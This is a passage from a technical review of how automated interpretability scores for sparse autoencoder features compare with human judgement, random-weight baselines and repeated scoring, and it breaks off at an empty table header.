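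Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared human and automated scores in *C2R*, a paper on a training method meant to stop an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. Three raters recruited at a university read 15 activating texts for each of 30 features, wrote their own explanation of the feature, and predicted whether it would be active in 15 new texts. GPT-5-mini also made predictions, using explanations written by a language model. Its predictions matched the raters' 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between the features' human and automated scores averaged 0.74.

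The two figures differ so much because most features in these SAEs are easy to predict. The automated scores averaged about 0.92, or roughly one mistake in 15 texts. When nearly all the scores are close together, a few disagreements can change their order. The table gives each rater's match rate as a number of disagreements.

| Rater | Predictions that matched | Disagreements out of 450 | Correlation across features |
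|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

Rater 3 disagreed with the model slightly more often than rater 1 but had a much higher correlation. The correlation depended more on where the ten or so disagreements happened to fall than on how many there were.

The match rate is the more impressive result. If a person and a model each got 92% right and made their mistakes independently, they would agree only about 85% of the time ($0.92^2 + 0.08^2$). They agreed 97.3% of the time, so they mostly made the same mistakes. Probably both had noticed the same pattern, which the feature did not quite follow.

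Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested a system that explains a feature by describing what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and promote words like "cute" and "lovely". A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers rated the plausibility of the same explanations for 40 features, without seeing the automated ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with DeepSeek's, and 0.87 with each other. They agreed less on whether a feature's input and output had the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no clear connection, choosing the same label for 70% of the features.

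For a medical study, *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the representations a search system uses to match questions with documents. Five medical experts read a passage and a language model's description of a unit, then judged on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the unit. There were 30 units and 30 passages, and half of the passages were activating. The experts' average answers correlated at 0.81 with the true activations and were right for 27 of the 30 passages.

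This shows that doctors can use the descriptions. Bouchacourt and Brison compared the experts' answers with the activations, not with the language model's answers, so they didn't compare human judgement with the study's automated score. The experts also answered for only one passage per unit on average, which is too few to give each unit a human score.

### Larger experiments with image models

Vision researchers have run human experiments on a much larger scale. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly and images that did not, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine models. The newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

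Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) then replaced the person with a program that judges how similar the images are. Their measure of "machine interpretability" correlated well with the existing human answers, and they tested its predictions in a new experiment with people. After these checks, they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Units in models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, which is similar to the 2009 result for topic models.

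The human evidence for this measure is far stronger than for any SAE score, but the task was rather easy. People only had to tell an image that activates a unit strongly from one that doesn't, so they could succeed without understanding how the unit responds to images in between. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues raise a similar objection to studies in which people check an explanation only against the images that activate a neuron most. These studies can't detect when the explanation also covers many images that the neuron ignores. Oikarinen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge images from the full range of activations, selected the most informative images, and used a statistical model to combine the noisy answers.

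### How precise the correlations are

A correlation based on a few dozen features is imprecise. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly constant, add and subtract the margin of error for $n$ features, and convert back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval} = \tanh\left(z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

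For Paulo and Belrose's main result, $r$ is 0.85 and $n$ is 56, so $z$ is 1.26 and the margin is 0.27. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.99 to 1.53, which converts back to an interval for $r$ from 0.76 to 0.91.

| Study | Compared with human judgement | Features | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Claude on the intruder test | 56 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
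| Paulo and Belrose | Fuzzing | 56 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Detection | 56 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| Jin and colleagues | Predictions by GPT-5-mini | 30 | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Liu and colleagues, rater 1 | Plausibility rated by DeepSeek | 40 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues, rater 2 | Plausibility rated by DeepSeek | 40 | 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.88 |

The intervals are only approximate for rank correlations and for the average over three raters in the C2R study. They also don't account for how the answers might have differed with other raters. Even so, they overlap too much to rank these methods by their agreement with people. A true correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with every row except the detection row and the top row, whose interval narrowly excludes it.

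### What the people were judging

The human checks tested different things, although they are often cited as if they all validated the same one. In the rating studies and the intruder test, people judged features. In the experiments by Bills and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, they judged explanations. In the C2R study, people wrote an explanation and then used it, so a disagreement with GPT-5-mini could have started at either step.

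An automated detection score depends on how well a language model can use one particular explanation. The obvious way to validate it would be to give people the same explanation and texts, then compare their accuracy with the scorer's for each feature. The medical study came closest, since its experts read the language model's descriptions and predicted activations from them, but it used too few passages per unit and didn't directly compare the experts with the scorer.

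This matters because a scorer can understand more than a human reader as well as less. A language model may be able to use the explanation "genitive plural endings in Finnish" perfectly, while most English speakers could do nothing with it. The detection score would then be high, which would be accurate for the model but not for most readers. Rare technical words caused the same problem with the neural topic models. The problem is harder to see when the raters are experts, and both Paulo and Belrose and Liu and colleagues are about as expert as raters can be. The C2R raters, who had high-school-level English, are probably closer to an ordinary reader.

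### How the choice of features affects agreement

Bouchacourt and Brison chose their 30 units at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the doctors' correlation of 0.81 with the true activations applies only to high-scoring units. For the wider set of units, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the activations, on texts like those in the training data. These two figures can't show whether the doctors are better at the task than the model, because the doctors and the model judged different units and the study averaged five doctors' answers.

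Choosing only high-scoring units also makes it impossible to tell whether the experts would have done just as well on low-scoring ones. Validation should show that people understand units with high scores and fail to understand units with low scores.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately including features with low, middle and high scores. But that choice tends to raise the correlation, because it is easier to agree on the order of very different things. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of $r$ in the sample corresponds to

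$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

among ordinary features, where $k$ is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the standard deviation in the sample. For a sample about one and a half times as spread out as ordinary features, $k$ is 0.64, and a correlation of 0.80 in the sample falls to 0.65.

Two language models agreed to the same degree in that study. GPT-5.6-Sol re-rated the explanations for all 250 features, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with DeepSeek's. It would be odd if DeepSeek really agreed better with people than with another language model given the same evidence and instructions. The wider spread of the 40 features is a likely explanation, though the models may also have applied the scale differently.

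### From single features to whole dictionaries

Most researchers use automated scores to compare dictionaries of features. Averaging the scores across a dictionary largely cancels out random errors on single features, as it did for whole topic models in Lau and colleagues' data.

Averaging over more features doesn't cancel out errors that favour one dictionary. A scorer that handles technical vocabulary better than people do will overrate every dictionary with many technical features. A study of single features can't detect this bias if all the features come from one dictionary, or if it doesn't compare the errors between dictionaries.

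In the C2R results, even a small bias of this kind could change the ranking. GPT-5-mini gave the C2R dictionaries an average score of 0.9239 and the standard version, Batch TopK, 0.9208. Each dictionary's score is based on 128 features with 15 texts each, or 1,920 predictions, so the difference amounts to about six predictions. At the mismatch rate in the human check, people would have answered about 52 of the 1,920 differently. If those changes helped Batch TopK slightly more than C2R, the order could reverse. Jin and colleagues say in their discussion of these scores that C2R does not significantly affect interpretability, which fits the figures. In their abstract, they say that C2R enhances interpretability, but a difference of about six predictions can't support that.

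They also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, which ranked all five designs in the same order. This is evidence that the scores are reliable, but it is little evidence that they are valid, since two models from the same company may well share a bias.

None of the SAE studies described here calculates how often dictionaries differ significantly in automated score but not in human judgement, as Hoyle and colleagues did for topic models. The calculation requires human scores for many features from each dictionary, but collecting them may not take long. Comparing two dictionaries doesn't require a precise human score for any single feature, so researchers could ask one intruder question about each of many features. If people find about 65% of the intruders, about 1,400 questions per dictionary would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points. At half a minute per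 question, comparing the two dictionaries would take about 24 hours of human work.

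## Reconstruction quality, random baselines and what a high score proves

The 2009 experiment compared how well topic models fit their data with how well people understood their topics. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for SAEs, in which people would judge features from a series of dictionaries with increasingly accurate reconstruction. Researchers have instead compared reconstruction with automated scores. They have also computed these scores for networks and SAEs with random parts, to test whether a high score is evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

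### Reconstruction and automated scores

For *SAEBench* (2025), the largest comparison, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. They ran eight tests on each one. One test measures reconstruction, one is the automated interpretability score (a version of detection), and most of the others measure whether a small group of features isolates a single concept.

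Reconstruction did not reliably predict the other results, and its relation to the interpretability score depended on how the team improved it. Letting more features be active at once improved reconstruction, but the sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret. Enlarging the dictionary generally improved both reconstruction and the interpretability score in every design. Karvonen and colleagues say that sparsity benefits "human interpretability", but a language model judged how interpretable the features were.

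The effect of sparsity resembles the 2009 result, but the effect of dictionary size is the opposite. Topic models with more topics fit better but had less coherent topics, while larger dictionaries scored higher. Part of that increase may come from the test, because random non-activating texts make even very specific features easy to pick out. A person who had to tell a feature for rail strikes from one for teachers' strikes might find the large dictionary harder to understand.

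Larger dictionaries did worse on other tests. One measures absorption, which happens when a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because more specific features already represent them. For example, a feature for words starting with S may miss an arbitrary 5% of them. Absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries to keep general features alongside specific ones. With fewer than 100 active features, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, but they did best on five of the eight tests, especially in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features.

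Karvonen and colleagues also give a theoretical example of good reconstruction without insight. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each and activating only one at a time, but its dictionary would be a list of everything the model had processed.

Some of the tests in SAEBench are doubtful. Chanin (2026), who also worked on the benchmark, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of the tests switch off a few features and check whether a classifier loses one concept and keeps the rest. On both tests, SAEs at some settings scored worse the longer they trained. On synthetic data, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower on one of these tests than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs did. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Some of the evidence that reconstruction fails to predict other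 qualities may therefore come from faulty measures of those qualities, although the absorption result doesn't depend on either test.

Chanin could not check the interpretability score in the same way, because the synthetic features have no texts for a language model to explain. The audit did include a harder comparison between four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, including all four reconstruction measures but not the interpretability score. Developers can see the effects of small changes clearly in reconstruction measures, which helps explain why they keep optimising reconstruction even though they know its limits. Perplexity appealed to developers of topic models for the same reason.

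The most relevant human evidence comes from blinded ratings of Gated SAEs in 2024. Gated SAEs reconstruct better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity, and raters found their features at least comparably interpretable. The ratings therefore gave no sign that better reconstruction made features harder to understand, but a comparison of two designs can't establish a trend.

### Human labels and human judges for image models

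Image researchers can use labels that people have already given to photographs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on two vision models. For each labelled concept, such as a striped belly in a collection of bird photographs, they looked for up to three features that were active on images with that label and inactive on the others.

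A feature can match a label by accident, for instance because striped birds tend to sit on branches. The team therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one concept, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast. Their score for this test is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added concept is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed concept. Suppose that adding spots switches on a "spotted" feature in 40% of pairs, and that removing the plain breast switches off a "plain" feature in 30%. The score is then 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. (These percentages are invented.)

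Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, the TAPAScore of three designs rose at first, then declined in larger dictionaries. But JumpReLU SAEs stayed roughly level on the bird photographs, and Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 features on the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

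This is evidence about how well the features agree with the labels people gave the photographs. Nobody looked at the features themselves, so a feature for a texture that every viewer would recognise gets no credit if the texture isn't on the list of labels.

In a 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people judged units from nine vision models, and the newer and larger models were no easier to interpret. The models also differed in fit, classifying between about 60% and 85% of test images correctly. When participants saw real photographs that activated a unit, they chose the right new image about 80% of the time, regardless of the model's accuracy. When they saw artificial images optimised to activate the unit, they did worse on the more accurate models. All the scores fell steeply when the team made the choice harder.

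The experiment had more than 1,900 participants, but it tested the networks' own units and measured the networks' performance by classification accuracy. It shows that better models don't automatically have clearer units, but it doesn't show whether better SAEs have clearer features.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if an interpretability method gives similar results for a trained network and a random one, those results can't be evidence of learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each model.

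| Version | What is random | Fuzzing, largest model | Spread over different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | Grows in later layers |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Overlaps with trained | Usually low |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | All weights except those that convert tokens to and from numbers | Overlaps with trained | Usually low |
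| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training | Overlaps with trained | Usually low |
| Control | The numbers that stand for a token, drawn afresh each time it occurs | Near chance | High |

The team trained a new SAE for each version at each layer they studied, with 64 times as many features as activations and 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the explanations and do the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained version and the three randomised ones overlapped. The detection results were similar. In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

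The similarity remained when the team trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many features as activation dimensions, and four features active at a time, reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs but had similar fuzzing scores. However, the team sampled 100 features per SAE, so they could have missed a small difference between versions.

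By contrast, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished well between random and trained single-layer networks, as Heap and colleagues recount. The wider gap in the smallest Pythia models fits this finding. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that passes a check on a small model will also pass it on a large one.

### Why a random network has features at all

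The control helps explain the result. In the three randomised versions, the word "tasks" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. Random weights scramble those numbers in the same way each time, so the activations still contain information about which word is present. In the control, the numbers for "tasks" change at every occurrence, so an SAE has no regularity to find.

Heap and colleagues give a simplified mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few active directions. It can then be written as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying the input by any matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

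$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

Multiplying by random weights leaves the list $\mathbf{z}$ unchanged. The same few items are active, each with a new direction, and an SAE can look for them as it would in a trained network. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments, passing data through a random two-layer network seemed to make it sparser, even if the data started with no structure. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from this effect and how much from structure in language.

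One feature of the untrained Pythia-6.9B is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a re-randomised version of the model, is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The automated explainer described this second feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A person would understand the feature better from the examples than from that description.

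To measure the difference between such features and more abstract ones, the team calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest texts, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to stay lower and did not rise in this way.

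The control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The control's features were active on many unrelated tokens, and nobody could explain them. The team learned more by plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for individual features. In the randomised networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation usually scored. Only the trained network also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had explanations that worked. The average fuzzing score hides these features because it mixes them with the single-word ones.

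Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary, and it can overstate or understate a feature's complexity. A feature for "strike", "Strike" and "strikes" has a fairly high entropy although it is simple. A feature that is active on "strike" only when it means a work stoppage has an entropy of 0, although the network must have learned to use the context. Testing the same word in different contexts would separate these cases better.

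### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and built three baselines by making parts of the SAE random. The first fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the rest. The second also starts with random decoder directions but lets them move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The third fixes the encoder's weights at random values and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

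In the summary results, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a labelled concept such as sentiment. On editing, they score 0.73 against 0.72. The editing test checks whether changing feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

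These figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features, averaged over three training runs. Each baseline in the table uses the type of random values that the team chose for its main experiments.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
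| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE that matches the trained one on editing is clearly behind on probing, and the one that comes closest on probing is far behind on editing. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" overstates the results as a whole. Many of the gaps are still surprisingly small, given that guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

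Some of the ties on editing are uninformative because the test hardly worked for any SAE. In one setting on Llama-3-8B, a baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5. It still scored 0.49 on editing, and the fully trained SAE scored only 0.53.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features per SAE and judged 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts for each feature. The BatchTopK SAE with directions kept near random values scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The team ran this test only once. If individual feature scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12 (a guess), 200 features per SAE are barely enough to detect a difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

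The near tie is less surprising because this score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and in this baseline the encoder could still learn. Randomising the encoder is the stricter test, and it did lower the score. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. Even if they had all scored 1 and the rest 0.7, the average would have been 0.79, well below 0.90.

It is also debatable how random the looser baseline is. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training favours. With 2,304 activations per token, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.09. This SAE therefore had considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95,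 however, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They did not report interpretability scores for the tighter limits.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic activations, each 100 numbers long, by adding up an average of 20 random directions from a set of 3,200. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted how many of the true directions each one recovered.

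When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three), although their explained variance was still about 0.67.

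Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, so reconstruction error doesn't show which is the true one. Likelihood has the same limitation for topic models.

The percentages probably don't carry over to language models. The synthetic data have one active direction for every five dimensions, whereas the Gemma SAEs with 160 active features have one for every fourteen. Directions are harder to separate when more of them are active per dimension. TopK's success did not carry over either, since its random baselines were again competitive on real activations. In Chanin's synthetic tests, which used a different design, the average cosine similarity between matched learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Yet nearly all of those SAEs scored above 0.99 on a probing test for single features, so the test was too easy to distinguish moderate recovery from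 good recovery.

### Clear features and learned features

One feature from the re-randomised Pythia-6.9B activates on the word "tasks". Anyone could understand it after three examples and predict where it will activate next. If the fuzzing score is meant to measure whether a person could understand the feature, a high score is correct. The only mistake would be to take the score as evidence that the network had learned a concept of tasks.

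The random baselines therefore don't show that automated scores diverge from human understanding. Showing that would require people to rate a mix of features from trained and random networks without knowing which is which. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues used human raters, although Korznikov and colleagues looked through some of the best-scoring features themselves and found many coherent. The scores would match human judgment if raters found the random features as clear as the trained ones, but would be invalid even as a measure of clarity if raters found the random features confusing. The intruder test would suit this experiment because it needs no written explanation.

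The baselines do refute the stronger claim that a high average score shows an SAE has found what the network learned. Heap and colleagues randomized the network, so the clear features they found can come only from the text and the way a network processes it. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but made the SAE partly random. Such an SAE can still have clear features because the network gives related texts similar activations, so even a random direction may pick out texts with something in common. The network has then learned something, but the SAE has not necessarily found the directions the network uses.

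A high score can mislead people who want to know what a network represents. An auditor looking for signs that a model recognises when a user is lying might find a feature with the explanation "lying" and a score of 0.95. The feature may be active only on words like "lie" and "lied", and a random network would have features like that too. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the model recognises lies in text that doesn't mention lying.

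A random baseline can't show that a particular feature was not learned. A trained network also has to represent which words are in the text, and a feature for "tasks" may be part of how it does so. Subtracting the baseline's average score doesn't give the share of learned features either. A trained SAE with an average score of 0.90 and a baseline with 0.88 could have entirely different kinds of features, as the entropy results suggest.

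Both teams present their results as a criticism of the metrics. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the revised title emphasizes the metrics. They say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric.

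Some tests do separate trained from random systems. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure about chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because individual words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the record of a game. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one on the same vision models. The untrained SAE matched human labels clearly less well, and its TAPAScore was almost zero. Two measures of whether each feature has a single meaning were much less sensitive to the difference, one on both sets of images and the other only on the bird photographs. However, an entirely untrained SAE is easier to beat than the partly trained ones of Korznikov and colleagues.

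The label-based tests start from concepts people have listed in advance, such as the parts of a bird. They can confirm that an SAE has found a listed concept, but researchers adopted SAEs largely to discover concepts nobody had thought to list. For those, researchers still depend on explanation scores or reading the texts themselves.

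## Unstable scores and answers given away by the test items

Random baselines test whether a high score is evidence about the network. A useful score should also stay about the same when measured again, and it should depend on the explanation. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when the scoring is repeated with small variations, and Chen measured how high a score can get without anyone reading the explanation.

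### Scoring the same features again

Van der Ben and colleagues scored features from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed only one part of the pipeline in each experiment. They used four text collections: the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. For each feature, they made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated it most strongly. Two explainers described the same texts. Gemini Flash, which did all the scoring, also reworded each explanation three times without changing its meaning.

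To summarise the results they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. Suppose the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of one feature have a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is then 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If the typical scores were more alike, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same noise would lower the ICC to 0.5.

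*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) explains that when the ICC is below 0.5, the unwanted variation is larger than the differences of interest, and reliability is evidently poor. An ICC estimated from real data can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

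| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on simulation and detection scores, and detection scores also stayed stable when a different model wrote the explanation. But across random draws, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation and purity was about zero, so a feature's score on one draw did not help predict its score on the next.

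For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about equations and algebraic expressions. Its simulation scores were −0.18, −0.01, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations therefore don't guarantee stable scores. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test texts.

The small number of test texts probably explains much of the instability in the scores. The simulation scorer gave only one number per text, so on a test of 20 texts, the size of the detection test, a feature with a true correlation of zero would get a score with a standard error of about 0.23. Within a single draw, simulation scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35 across features, so chance could account for a large part of the differences between them.

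Detection has a milder version of this problem. With ten activating and ten non-activating texts, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the features' scores within a draw. The ICC is low mainly because the features scored so much alike. More testing would help. If one draw has an ICC of $R$ and the errors are independent, the average of $m$ draws has an ICC of

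$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

Averaging ten draws would raise the ICC for detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.7. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 200 texts, ten times as many as here, so their scores for single features were probably more stable than these results suggest.

Fuzzing did badly throughout, even when only the wording changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But their fuzzing scores generally averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. The scorer could hardly do this version of the task for any feature, so there were few real differences between features for the ICC to detect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this implementation than against fuzzing in general.

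A low ICC across text collections doesn't necessarily mean the score is faulty. One Pythia feature got explanations about diseases and bacteria on three collections and about computer viruses on the code collection. It scored well on all four and plausibly represents infection in a broad sense. Another feature got an explanation about products and services on the Pile, with a simulation score of 0.81, and one about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, with a score of 0.44. That feature may have little to respond to in an encyclopedia. But specialised features can't fully explain the low ICC, because reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

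The collection also determines which features get a score. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, only 190 were active in all four samples. Requiring ten activating texts per feature would have removed about half of the Apertus features.

### Steady averages and reshuffled rankings

Researchers often use scores to pick features for closer study, and then the order at the top of the list matters most. To measure it, van der Ben and colleagues took the $k$ highest-scoring features under two conditions and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share $s$ features, this gives

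$$\text{overlap} = \frac{s}{2k-s}$$

Two top-ten lists that share three features contain 17 different features, so their overlap is 3/17, or 0.18. Two random lists of $k$ features drawn from $N$ would overlap by roughly $k/(2N-k)$, which is 10/490, or 0.02, for top-ten lists drawn from 250 features. The team divides the observed overlap by this chance value to get the lift, which is about 8.6 here. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

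Across random draws, the top-ten lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. For detection, it was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. A published list of a dictionary's ten "most interpretable" features would therefore probably have been almost entirely different if it had been based on another draw.

Meanwhile, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws. An average can stay stable even when individual scores change a lot. If three features score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one draw and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 on the next, the average is 0.6 both times, although the best feature has become the worst. With a few hundred features, random gains and losses almost cancel out.

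Comparing top-ten lists is a harsh test for a score as coarse as detection. When a different explainer described the Pythia features, detection had an ICC of 0.75, but its lift of 2.6 corresponds to only one shared feature in the top ten. Detection scores move in steps of 0.05, so many features tie, and the program's sort order can decide which ones make the list. Features with middling scores may keep their ranks much better than the lift suggests.

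The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, and they mostly were across text collections, explainers and wordings. Random differences between draws should largely cancel over 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features, and they should not follow the same pattern in two unrelated models, so something about each draw probably affected all the features alike. For example, a fixed random seed could have picked texts from the same positions in every feature's list.

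The version of the ICC used for the draws assumes no such shifts, and Liljequist and colleagues call it misleading when whole measurements shift up or down together. A rough correction from the published averages and standard deviations raises the simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus, which are both still poor. The lift, which depends only on the order of the features, also shows that the rankings really changed.

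### Pipeline choices and SAE design

The team also compared three SAE designs (standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from the pipeline. The shares below exclude variation due to differences between features and come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat different figures for some of them. Pythia is again first.

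| Score | Collection | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
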